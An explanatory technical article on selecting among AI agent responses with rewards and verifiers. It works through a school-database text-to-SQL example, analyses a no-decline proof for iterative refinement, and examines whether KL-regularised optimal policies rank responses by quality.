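# When a reward ranks responses as the optimal policy would: what a true verifier requires in agentic tasks

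## Background: agents that generate, score and select

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by repeatedly taking an action, such as running a command, and using the result to choose the next one. Agents can write software, operate websites and search databases. The same agent can finish a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, partly because the model picks its actions by random sampling, as Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*.

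If an agent succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, one can let it try several times, score each attempt and keep the one with the highest score. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) classes this as a method of test-time scaling, which uses more computation while a model is answering and leaves its weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. The benefit of the extra attempts depends on how well the scores identify the successful ones.

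### A question about school records

Text-to-SQL means turning a question in plain language into a query in SQL, the language used to query most databases. Researchers often measure progress on this task with BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 questions about 95 databases, with each question paired with a reference query written by a human annotator. *On the Role of Feedback in Test-Time Scaling of Agentic AI Workflows* (Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example a question about BIRD's database of Californian schools: "Which active district has the highest average score in Reading?"

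The query has to combine two tables. One lists every school with its district and whether it is active. The other gives each school's average reading score on the SAT, a US college admissions test. The query has to match the tables by school code, drop the inactive schools, rank the rest by score and return the top school's district.

The word "average" causes the trouble in this question. Chakraborty and colleagues print two queries that language models produced for it. One returns the district whose schools have the highest mean score. The other ranks each district by its single best school. Suppose district A has two schools, with scores of 640 and 460, and district B has two, with scores of 590 and 580. The first query returns B, whose mean is 585 against A's 550, while the second returns A. Both queries run without error, and each returns one believable name.

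### Policies, responses and trajectories

The task x is the question together with a description of the tables, and the response y is, here, a query. A policy is a rule π that gives each possible response a probability, π(y|x). A language model is a policy. It writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole query is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. On the school question, a model might put half its probability on queries that average over the district, a fifth on queries that look for the best single school, and the rest on queries with some mistake in them, so it may well answer differently if asked twice.

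Many agents take several steps before they answer. An agent querying a database might list the tables, try a query, get an error because it used the wrong column name, correct the name and then submit. A trajectory is the full record of such a run, made up of the agent's actions and what the environment returned. Bhandari and colleagues define the agent's state at any point in the run as the instructions and the task, followed by every action and observation so far. The run ends when the agent submits or runs out of time or room for more text.

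The trajectory can then take the place of y. Its probability depends partly on the environment, since the database determines which error messages come back. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) handles this by including the environment's behaviour in the policy, so that a single π gives the probability of a whole run. The same notation therefore applies whether the response is a one-line query or an hour of work at a terminal.

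The reference policy, π0, is the model we have and sample from. The target policy, π*, is the optimal policy, whose responses we would like to have. On the school question, π* would put most of its probability on queries that answer what the user meant to ask. It is an ideal that we usually can't access.

### Why choose instead of retrain

If a model gives good queries too little probability, the direct remedy is to change the model. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. In *CSC-SQL* (2025), for example, training samples six responses per question, and the reward weights are 1.0 for a correct result from the database and 0.1 for correct format.

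Adjusting a model's weights requires access to them. Hwang and colleagues divide agents into those with open weights, which anyone with the hardware can train, and black-box agents, whose models a company keeps on its own machines. The most capable models are mostly black-box. Customers use them through an API, which takes in text and returns text.

Chat interfaces to frontier models hide even the probabilities, according to *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026). Some providers reveal a few of them. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) describes interfaces that return log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens at each step. These are not enough to compute π0(y|x) for an arbitrary query, because π0(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, and the probability of any token outside the top five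 is missing.

The user of a black-box agent can draw responses from π0 but cannot alter it, and often cannot tell how probable a given response was. The user controls only the input text, how many responses to draw and which to keep.

### Best-of-N

Selecting a response requires a reward, a number R(x, y) that scores a response y to a task x. A verifier is any procedure that scores or accepts responses, whether or not its judgments are correct. Chakraborty and colleagues use "reward" and "verifier" for the same function. For a whole run, the reward often comes only at the end, when a verifier checks the final state and returns 0 or 1.

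Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward:

1. Send the task to the model N times and collect N independent responses.
2. Compute R(x, y) for each.
3. Return the response with the highest reward, and break ties at random.

Suppose an agent generates N = 4 queries for the school question. The first uses a District column that the score table does not have, so it fails. *Are Diffusion Language Models Good Database Analysts?* (2026) reports a model making this mistake on the same question. The second query filters for schools with the status "active" where the table has "Active", and returns no rows. The third averages over each district, and the fourth picks the district with the best single school.

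The reward here is a rule that *GradeSQL* (Tritto, Farano and colleagues, 2025) tested as a baseline. A query scores 0 if it fails, 0.5 if it runs but returns no rows, and 1 if it returns at least one row. The four queries score 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. Best-of-N rejects the two useless queries but picks at random between the other two, although choosing between those was the difficult part.

When queries only read from a database, making four attempts takes little more than running one attempt four times. Repeating whole runs is harder because N independent trajectories need N copies of the environment. Bhandari and colleagues note that it is unclear where those copies would come from if the agent is working on somebody's own computer. Their variant draws N candidate actions at each turn, has a second model select one, and executes only that one, so selection happens many times within a run instead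 of once at the end.

### Iterative refinement

The alternative is to draw responses one after another and let each build on the best so far. Call the best response after t rounds ŷₜ. One round goes like this:

1. Put the task, ŷₜ and some feedback into the prompt, and draw a new response y from π0.
2. Compare R(x, y) with R(x, ŷₜ).
3. If the new reward is higher, y becomes the best so far. If not, ŷₜ stays.

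The same four queries can go through this loop in the same order and with the same reward. The failed query scores 0 and is the best so far because it is the only one. The model receives it with an instruction to do better and writes the query that returns nothing, which scores 0.5 and replaces it. The averaging query then scores 1 and becomes the new best. The best-school query also scores 1, but the averaging query stays because the reward has not risen. If the best-school query had come before the averaging query, it would have stayed instead. Refinement therefore breaks the tie by order of arrival, which is no better a reason than the coin toss in best-of-N.

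The feedback in step 1 can take several forms. In Chakraborty and colleagues' version, the prompt contains the better and the worse of the last two responses, with an instruction to improve on the better one and avoid the mistakes of the other. A second model can add written comments, for instance that a join between tables is unnecessary. The score therefore determines which response is kept and also affects the next draw. A wrong score spoils only one choice in best-of-N, but in refinement the wrongly chosen response also goes into the next prompt as the example to improve on.

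Best-of-N can also draw all N samples in parallel, while refinement has to run its rounds one after another.

### Rules, judgements and what the user wanted

The reward with the values 0, 0.5 and 1 is heuristic, meaning that a fixed rule, test or metric produces it. A stricter heuristic for database queries is whether the query returns the same rows as the reference query. In text-to-SQL research, execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the generated query passes this test. Training often combines several such checks. *ReToolSQL* (2026) gives some reward for a query that runs, a little more for a non-empty result, and the most for the right result.

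The two heuristics differ in when they can be used. Anyone can check whether a query runs, but checking whether it returns the expected rows requires a reference answer. Benchmarks and training sets include reference answers, but users usually don't have one, since they would not need the agent if they already had the expected rows.

A learned reward comes from a model's judgement. The model may just be prompted for a verdict. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 models in their database experiments both to write the queries and to predict the reward. Alternatively, the model may be trained to judge queries. Tritto and colleagues generated many queries for BIRD's training questions, labelled each one by whether its rows matched the reference, and trained a model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a query is correct. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "Yes".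 This can be any number between 0 and 1, so it can give different scores to two queries that both run and return a row.

In their comparison, they sampled 32 queries from OmniSQL-7B, a small model trained on SQL, for each of 1,534 BIRD questions. They counted a query as correct if it returned the reference rows.

| What one keeps | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The first query | 63.89% |
| The best by the heuristic reward | 66.04% |
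| The best by the learned reward | 68.90% |
| A perfect choice from the 32 | 80.57% |

Always choosing the best candidate would have scored almost 17 points higher than taking the first query. The heuristic reward achieved about an eighth of that gain and the learned one about three tenths. Correct queries were among the candidates, but selecting by score mostly missed them. *JudgeSQL* (2025) also describes how, as the pool of candidates grows, the difficulty shifts from writing a plausible query to selecting the one that fits the question.

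"Correct" in that table still means agreement with the annotator, whose query is not always what the user wanted. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026), an audit of text-to-SQL benchmarks, lists the school question as ambiguous because "average score" can refer to one school's score or to the mean across a district. The reference query uses the first reading, so it finds the school with the highest score and returns that school's district. With the invented numbers above, the expected answer is district A. The averaging query returns B and is marked wrong, though many people who asked about a district's average would have wanted B.

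Such errors are common. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37% of the annotations in BIRD's development set, the part that researchers test on, are faulty, and their manual check of 200 random questions found errors in 34%. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate of 52.8% for a smaller official subset. In one of its examples, also about schools, the question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query includes kindergarten. The audits report different rates partly because they define an error differently.

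Returning the expected rows is therefore a proxy reward, one that stands in for the outcome we care about. A query with the wrong logic can also earn this reward if it happens to return the right rows on the data at hand. The learned reward in *GradeSQL* is a less direct proxy, because its training labels came from the reference rows, including faulty ones. Whether a query runs is a much cruder proxy than either.

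Best-of-N and iterative refinement work with any of these scores. Both compare the scores of two responses and keep the higher-scoring one, without checking that the user would have preferred it. Every agent of this kind therefore raises the question of what must be true of the score for the higher-scoring response to be the better one. Chakraborty and colleagues stated a condition under which it is.

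## The ordering condition and what it guarantees

In Appendix B.3, Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the reward ranks responses in order of their probability under the target policy, π*. Under this condition, they show that iterative refinement never replaces its best response with one that is less probable under π*. The proof takes for granted that responses more probable under π* are better.

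### Two forms of the assumption

Chakraborty and colleagues first write the assumption as an equation:

R(x, y) = f(π*(y|x)) / Z

Here f is a monotonic function and Z is a normalising constant. Computing a reward from this formula is usually impossible because π* is unavailable. The assumption is only that the reward takes the values the formula would give, however the reward is obtained.

They then restate it as an implication about any two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same task:

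if R(x, y₁) > R(x, y₂), then π*(y₁|x) > π*(y₂|x)

This implication is the ordering condition.

The implication follows from the equation only if f is non-decreasing, meaning that the reward never falls as the probability rises. "Monotonic" is too weak a condition because it also covers decreasing functions such as f(p) = −p, which would give the highest reward to the least probable response. Z also has to be positive and the same for every response to the task. Both f and Z can change from one task to the next, because the loop never compares responses to different tasks.

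If f is non-decreasing, a response with a higher reward must also have a higher probability, since otherwise f would decrease somewhere. But a higher probability does not always bring a higher reward, because f can have flat stretches. For example, if f(p) is 0 for every p below 0.15 and equals p from there on, responses with probabilities 0.05 and 0.10 both get a reward of 0. A strictly increasing f, like the logarithm, has no flat stretches, so a higher probability always brings a higher reward too.

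The ordering condition also implies the equation. If two responses are equally probable, their rewards must be equal, because the condition requires a response with a higher reward to be more probable. The reward therefore depends on the response only through its probability and cannot fall as the probability rises, and this is the equation with a non-decreasing f. For a given task, then, the ordering condition and the equation with a non-decreasing f are the same assumption, while the equation with a strictly increasing f is a stronger one. The difference matters, but Chakraborty and colleagues don't say which they mean.

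### The proof, line by line

As before, ŷₜ is the best response after t rounds of refinement. The model draws the next candidate from π0(·|x, ŷₜ), and the loop accepts it only if its reward exceeds that of ŷₜ.

To track progress, the authors define a distance from a response y* of the target policy:

d(ŷ, y*) = π*(y*|x) − π*(ŷ|x)

This is a difference between two probabilities and doesn't depend on how similar the responses look. Two queries that differ by one letter can be far apart on this measure if that letter breaks one of them.

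The first step is to add and subtract π*(ŷₜ|x) in the distance after the round:

d(ŷₜ₊₁, y*) = [π*(y*|x) − π*(ŷₜ|x)] − [π*(ŷₜ₊₁|x) − π*(ŷₜ|x)]

The first bracket is the distance before the round. The second is the change in the best response's probability during the round, and the proof needs this change not to be negative. If the loop rejected the new response, nothing changed and the bracket is zero. If the loop accepted it, its reward was higher, so by the ordering condition its probability under π* is higher and the bracket is positive. Either way we subtract something that is at least zero, which gives

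d(ŷₜ₊₁, y*) ≤ d(ŷₜ, y*)

The same holds in every round, so the distance never rises.

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the sign of the second bracket to their acceptance rule, but that rule only ensures that the *reward* never falls. The ordering condition is needed to connect the reward to π*. Just after the proof, they add that everything depends on the reward being aligned with the optimal distribution.

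The printed version has two index errors, both easy to fix. Its chain of equations starts with d(ŷₜ, y*) instead of d(ŷₜ₊₁, y*), so it shows only that d(ŷₜ, y*) is no greater than itself. The acceptance rule compares the reward of yₜ to decide whether to accept yₜ₊₁.

The paper defines y* as a sample from π*, which can be an improbable response. The loop can then produce a response more probable than y* under π*, making d negative. For d to never be negative and to reach zero only when the loop's response is as probable as any other, y* has to be the most probable response. The inequality holds either way as long as y* stays fixed from round to round, because π*(y*|x) appears on both sides and cancels. One could drop y* and state the result as π*(ŷₜ₊₁|x) ≥ π*(ŷₜ|x).

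### Four responses in turn

Suppose the model proposes four responses, A, B, C and D, in that order, and π* gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.20. The remaining 0.35 is spread thinly over many other responses, so C is the most probable response, y*. A reward that meets the condition might score them 2, 1, 4 and 3. The right half of the table shows what happens if C and D swap scores.

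| New response | Probability under π* | Correct score | Best so far | d | Score with C and D swapped | Best so far | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2 | A | 0.20 | 2 | A | 0.20 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | A | 0.20 | 1 | A | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 4 | C | 0 | 3 | C | 0 |
| D | 0.20 | 3 | C | 0 | 4 | D | 0.10 |

With correct scores, the loop moves to C and stays there, but with the swap it reaches C, then replaces it with D and ends at 0.20.

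Other mistakes do less harm. If the reward swaps the scores of A and D instead, the run is the same as with correct scores, because the loop never compares A with D. If it swaps A and B, the loop drops from 0.10 to 0.05 in the second round, then recovers when C arrives. If the loop had stopped after two responses, it would have ended with B.

Four responses make six pairs, but this run compares only three of them: B with A, C with A, and D with C. Only errors on pairs that the loop compares can hurt it. Those pairs are hard to predict because they depend on the order in which responses arrive and, in refinement, also on earlier decisions, since the best response so far goes into the next prompt. In best-of-N with the same four responses, the reward only needs to score C above each of the others, and the order among A, B and D doesn't matter.

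This also shows how much of the condition is necessary. Suppose a reward scores y₁ above y₂ although y₁ is less probable under π*. If y₂ is the best so far and the model then proposes y₁, the loop gets worse. So to guarantee that no run gets worse, a higher reward must never go with a lower probability, at least among pairs that the model can produce in that order. This is slightly weaker than the authors' condition, which also forbids different scores for equally probable responses, even though swapping one such response for another leaves d unchanged.

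### A constant reward meets the condition

If every response gets a reward of 1, no response scores above another, so the "if" part of the ordering condition is never true and the condition holds vacuously. In the equation, f is constant, and a constant function is non-decreasing. The loop never gets worse because it keeps A forever and d stays at 0.20. Best-of-N with this reward and random tie-breaking is the same as drawing one response.

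So the result rules out decline but doesn't guarantee improvement. A strictly increasing f would exclude the constant reward. C would then have to score above A, so the loop would move to C when it was drawn. After any number of rounds, the best response so far would be the most probable one drawn, or tied with it.

Many real rewards are somewhere in between. The rule that scores a query 0, 0.5 or 1 gave the same top score to both readings of the school question. If π* prefers one reading, the tie doesn't violate the ordering condition, but it doesn't show which reading is better.

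The guarantee also depends on how the acceptance rule treats ties. Chakraborty and colleagues accept a new response only if its reward is strictly higher. If the loop also accepted ties, then with the constant reward every new response would replace the last, and the probabilities would run 0.10, 0.05, 0.30, 0.20. Because the probability falls twice, the guarantee would be false even though the ordering condition still held.

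Some search methods accept ties. Glasmachers (2017), in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy*, analysed one of the oldest, which keeps a single candidate solution, varies it at random, and replaces it if the new version scores at least as well. Accepting ties is harmless there because the score is itself the quantity to optimise. But two responses with equal R can differ in π*, unless f is strictly increasing.

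### What the generator has to supply

Even when f is strictly increasing, the reward can only be used to choose among the responses the model proposes, and the proof holds whatever those responses are. If every query the model writes for the school question uses a nonexistent column, the loop will end with one of those queries.

Another result in Appendix A.1 does depend on the generator, π0. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the average reward of responses from π* exceeds that of responses from π0 by at most the largest possible reward times the total variation distance between the two policies. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the two policies are close, a single draw from π0 earns nearly the optimal reward on average. The refinement proof does not use this bound, which covers only one draw.

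Researchers in evolutionary computation, where keep-the-best rules are standard, treat the two properties separately. In *Novel Analysis of Population Scalability in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011), the search never gets worse because the selection rule replaces the best individual only with a fitter one, and it can reach an optimum from any starting point because of the mutation step.

Glasmachers quantified the generator's contribution. Let p be the probability that the next draw is strictly better than the current solution, and let u be the highest density of the sampling distribution. The volume of the set of better solutions measures the remaining room for improvement. In a continuous problem without ties, for any q between 0 and p, the next draw reduces that volume by at least (p − q)/u with probability at least q.

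Each of the best possible draws, which together have probability q, beats a band of other solutions that are also better than the current one. This band has probability p − q. Since the density is never above u, the band's volume is at least (p − q)/u. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, each round has at least a one-in-ten chance of shrinking the volume by at least 0.1/u. With p = 0, the bound is zero, however good the comparisons are.

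Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MARINE*, proved an improvement theorem for language-model agents that includes an assumption about the generator. In their system several agents try in each round to improve on a shared reference trajectory. They assume that the evaluator can pick out, for each aspect of quality, the segment with the smallest error. They also assume that the chance of one new candidate beating the reference stays above some fixed p > 0. If round k then draws at least 2 ln k / |ln(1 − p)| candidates, every round from some point on brings an improvement, with probability as close to 1 as one likes. (The printed formula has a stray minus sign, which would make the number of candidates negative.)

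This is because the chance that every candidate in round k fails is then at most 1/k², and the sum of these bounds from round K onward approaches zero as K grows. With p = 0.1, the schedule requires 44 candidates in round 10 and 88 in round 100.

It is hard to believe that p stays above a fixed floor over many rounds, though. Zhang and colleagues argue that the chance of beating the reference falls steadily as the reference improves. And if responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so strict improvement must eventually stop. The paper's results are consistent with a falling p. On BrowserComp-ZH, a Chinese benchmark of questions that need multi-step web research, the larger model scored 35.6%, 41.2%, 44.3% and 46.0% after one to four rounds of refinement, with each gain smaller than the last. An evaluator that has trouble ranking responses of similar quality could also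 produce this pattern.

*Introducing Elitist Black-Box Models* (2015) shows that search methods that keep only the best solutions found so far can be exponentially slower than methods without this restriction, even on some quite simple classes of functions. Under the strict version of this restriction, a search cannot restart from a random point, because it would have to discard the new point unless that point was already among the best. An agent might face a similar problem if it can reach a better query only through a rewrite that temporarily breaks the query. But a language model can rewrite a whole query in one draw, so it is unclear how often this would matter.

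### Loops that keep the latest response

The proof also depends on the loop keeping its best response, but many agents continue from the latest revision instead. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied loops in which a verifier checks a plan and a repairer rewrites it. They rated each verifier by J, which is 1 minus its false acceptance rate minus its false rejection rate, so a perfect verifier has J = 1 and one no better than chance has J = 0.

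One experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, used a good verifier (J = 0.805) but repaired every answer five times regardless of the verdict. The share of valid answers fell from 0.727 to 0.097. In six of the eight settings tested, validity fell steadily, and a single repair made a valid answer invalid with a probability between 0.615 and 0.938. These were largely stress tests, so falls of this size are probably not typical. But a reward that ranks responses correctly does not protect a loop that always takes the latest response.

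As a fallback, Wu and colleagues let the verifier vote M times on each candidate and replace the current one only if the newcomer gets at least δ more votes. If the current candidate is valid and the newcomer is not, the probability of a wrong replacement is at most

exp(−(MJ + δ)² / (2M))

With M = 8 and δ = 5, the bound is about 0.9% for a verifier with J = 0.46 and 21% for one with J = 0. The bound for several rounds is the one-round bound times the number of rounds. For noisy verifiers, a small probability of getting worse thus replaces the guarantee of "no decline". In a test with a nearly useless verifier (J = 0.03), the fraction of valid answers was 0.793 under the rule, 0.803 with no repair, and 0.057 after five unconditional repairs.

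The margin lowers performance when repair works. In the one setting where repeated repair helped, the rule reached 0.810 and unconditional repair reached 0.875. The bound also assumes that the votes are independent given whether the candidate is valid. If the verifier accepts a convincing wrong answer every time, taking eight votes is no better than taking one.

### Verifiers that only pass or fail

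Many verifiers give only a pass or a fail, so R is 1 or 0. Rewards then differ only between a passing response and a failing one, so the ordering condition requires only that every passing response be more probable under π* than every failing one.

Five of the sixteen ways to mark A, B, C and D as pass or fail meet the condition. The verifier can pass nothing, C alone, C and D, everything except B, or all four. If it passes everything except B, the loop keeps A, since A arrives first and nothing can score above 1. The loop stays at 0.10 even though C, with 0.30, arrives two rounds later. If only C passes, the loop ends at C.

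A single exception breaks the condition. If B, C and D pass and A fails, the loop moves from A to B and stays there, at 0.05, because C and D can only tie with B. This could happen even with a verifier that makes no mistakes, if B were a correct query in an unusual style and A were a wrong query that π* made more probable.

### The undefined "true verifier"

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that their argument highlights "the criticality and accuracy of a true verifier in these agentic tasks", and cite a 2025 paper by Setlur and colleagues in support. They do not define "true verifier". Their proof shows that a reward with the right order is enough to prevent decline, but it does not compare more and less accurate verifiers. Support for the claim about accuracy has to come from elsewhere, such as their experiments with degraded scores.

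The ordering condition alone cannot define a true verifier, because a constant reward meets it without verifying anything. Requiring f to be strictly increasing would exclude the constant reward. But it would also exclude every pass/fail verifier, even one that is always right about correctness, whenever π* gives three responses three different probabilities, because two scores cannot separate three responses.

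*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) instead defines the verifier as a function that returns the final correctness label, 0 or 1. A separate reward model gives a real-valued score that serves only as a proxy for this label. The score and the label are linked by the probability that a response with a given score is correct. Such a verifier is accurate by definition, but it meets the ordering condition only if π* gives every correct response a higher probability than every incorrect one.

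## Whether the optimal policy's probabilities measure quality

In the no-decline proof, a rise in π*(ŷ|x) counts as an improvement. This is correct only if π* gives better responses higher probabilities. Chakraborty and colleagues describe π* as an optimal policy that generates the ideal response, but they don't say what it is optimal for. Under the definition that most training methods use, a better response can be less probable than a worse one. A perfectly accurate reward can then fail the ordering condition, and the loop can discard its best response when it uses a reward that meets the condition.

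### What the policy is optimal for

Let r(x, y) be the reward that defines the optimum, as distinct from R(x, y), the score that the loop uses. The simplest objective is the expected reward,

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all responses y. If a single response has the highest r, the maximum of J puts all the probability on it, because any probability placed elsewhere lowers the sum. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, call this a degenerate policy, since it never varies its answer.

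All other responses then have probability 0, so they are unordered. For example, if three queries have r equal to 2, 1 and 0, π* gives them probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. A loop that moves from the worst query to the middle one has made progress, but the distance d stays at 1. Even using r itself as the loop's score breaks the ordering condition, because r is higher for the middle query than for the worst one, but their probabilities are equal.

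If several responses tie for the best, any split of the probability among them is optimal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed which split training produces. In their simplified model, the logarithm of the ratio between two responses' probabilities, pᵢ/pⱼ, changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is the advantage, a response's reward minus the current average. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and current probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The average reward is 0.7, so both good responses have an advantage of 0.3, and pa is 0.12 for one and 0.09 for the other. The one that started ahead pulls further ahead. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the policy ends up on a single outcome even when rewards are equal. (This needs at least one worse response. If all rewards were equal, every advantage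 would be zero and nothing would move.) The starting point then decides which of two equally good responses becomes the more probable.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), most papers maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, while some methods drop all such regularisation. ProRL, another method in the survey, periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the model in training, so its optimal policy changes during training. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen et al. (2026) point out that the reward, the reference model, the type of regulariser and its strength jointly define the target. A task therefore has no single optimal policy until all four are specified.

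### The optimum with a penalty

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

which is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. To find its maximum, define a policy p by

p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

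where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(p/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for r in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖p)

Since β log Z(x) does not depend on π, J is highest when KL(π‖p) is zero, which means π = p. The optimal policy is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes, this maximiser is unique and gives every response a non-zero probability, provided the reference does. The penalty thus gets rid of the zeros, but the probability is now a product of two things, and only one of them is about quality. Solving for the reward gives

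r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a task, so the reward ranks responses by the ratio π*/π_ref, which measures how much more probable a response is under the target than under the reference. A high π* alone could mean that the response is good or just that the reference already produced it often.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used training method, relies on this formula. It trains on pairs of responses, each labelled with the one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ at σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The older procedure fits a reward model to these choices and then runs reinforcement learning against it. DPO instead replaces r with β log(π_θ/π_ref), where π_θ is the model in training. The unknown β log Z(x) cancels when one reward is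 subtracted from the other, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

Hu and colleagues call β log(π_θ/π_ref) the implicit reward. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) add in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that any model that reaches the optimum has such a reward, even if its developers never used one. Some developers train reward models for agents in this form. A model's implicit reward and its probabilities can rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

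### A better response with a lower probability

Suppose the reference policy rarely produces the best response to some task, perhaps because it needs an unusual join. The table gives π* for three strengths of the penalty.

| Response | r | π_ref | π*, β = 1 | π*/π_ref, β = 1 | π*, β = 0.5 | π*, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 3.14 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
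| Worst | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

With β = 1, the best response is three times as probable under the optimal policy as under the reference, but the middle response is still more than four times as probable as the best. The ratio column ranks the responses in the right order, unlike the optimal policy's probabilities.

Suppose the loop holds the middle response, draws the best one, and uses r as its score. It correctly accepts the new response. But the held response's probability under π* falls from 0.69 to 0.16, and d rises from 0 to 0.54, so the loop has got worse by the measure in the proof.

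Suppose the loop uses a score that meets the ordering condition perfectly, such as π* itself. If the loop holds the best response and draws the middle one, it replaces the best with the middle one. The user ends up with a response worth 1 instead of 2, even though the guarantee holds at every step.

The best response is the more probable one only if 0.05·exp(2/β) > 0.60·exp(1/β), which requires exp(1/β) > 12, or β < 1/ln 12 ≈ 0.40. Below that value, the difference in reward outweighs the reference policy's 12-to-1 odds in favor of the other response.

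### How small β has to be

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, proved a general version in October 2026. They train models on lists of responses ranked from best to worst. For two neighbours in such a list, let Δ be the gap between their scores at the optimum and let b be the logarithm of the reference's odds in favour of the lower-ranked one. Then

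log[π*(higher)/π*(lower)] = Δ/β − b

If b is zero or negative, the reference does not oppose the ranking and any β will do. Otherwise the order survives if β ≤ Δ/b. The whole ranking survives, on every task, if β is no greater than the smallest Δ/b among all neighbouring pairs with positive b. In the example, the best and middle responses have Δ = 1 and b = ln 12, which gives the same 0.40. (At exactly that value the two are equally probable, which the theorem allows and the ordering condition does not.)

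The bound is hard to satisfy because β must be below the smallest Δ/b over all tasks and responses. Haldar and colleagues trained with β = 0.1. With that value, a score gap of 1 can overcome reference odds of up to e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1. Long texts can reach such odds through a small difference in length. If each token multiplies the probability of a response by 0.6 on average, a response that is 20 tokens longer than another is about e¹⁰ times less probable. Pairs of nearly equal quality can require a much smaller β. With Δ = 0.01 and reference odds of 1,000 to 1, β would have to be below 0.0015. The smallest Δ/b may be zero, and then no positive β satisfies the bound.

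A very small β also brings π* close to the policy that maximises reward alone. The weaker responses are still ordered by probability, but those probabilities are tiny. At β = 0.1, the worst response in the example has a probability of about 1 in 70 million.

A real model may not get near this optimum, either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 0 and 1 and a model that cannot represent the ideal target exactly. When β is small, the training objective favours the reachable policy with the largest share of valid responses, almost regardless of its divergence from the reference. Suppose one policy always writes the same query, is valid 99% of the time and has a divergence of 3. Another writes many kinds of correct query, is valid 98% of the time and has a divergence of 0.5. The narrow policy gains 0.01 in validity and adds 2.5 in divergence, so it scores higher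 on the objective when β is below 0.004. The paper predicts this collapse only qualitatively, but it is a reason to doubt that lowering β would produce a model whose probabilities rank responses well.

Another option is to weaken the reference directly. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) studies a more general optimum, which in the notation used here is proportional to π_ref(y|x)^α · exp(r(x, y)/β). The usual case is α = 1. With α = 0 the reference drops out, and π* ranks responses by r whatever β is. In the example with β = 1, π* ranks the responses correctly once α falls below 1/ln 12, again about 0.40. But the reference also keeps probability away from garbled text. Without it, r would have to give a sensible score to every string the model could write.

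### What trained models do

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, compared this theory with the chat models of the time. If a share q of raters prefers one response and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the odds that perfect training would give that response are the reference's odds times

(q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

When 80% of raters agree, q/(1 − q) is 4. This overturns reference odds of up to 4 to 1 when β = 1, and up to about a million to 1 when β = 0.1.

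Chen and colleagues used the formula to work out how often a perfectly trained model would give the preferred response the higher probability. They tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on AlpacaFarm, a set of human preferences. They tried a range of β values because the ideal accuracy depends on β. The median ideal accuracy was between 93% and 99%, depending on the model, but the measured accuracy was 40% to 42%.

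Random guessing would score 50%. Length probably explains much of the shortfall, since people usually prefer longer responses, which have lower probabilities. After dividing each log-probability by the response's length, Chen and colleagues measured 53% or 54%, compared with ideal medians of 73% to 98%.

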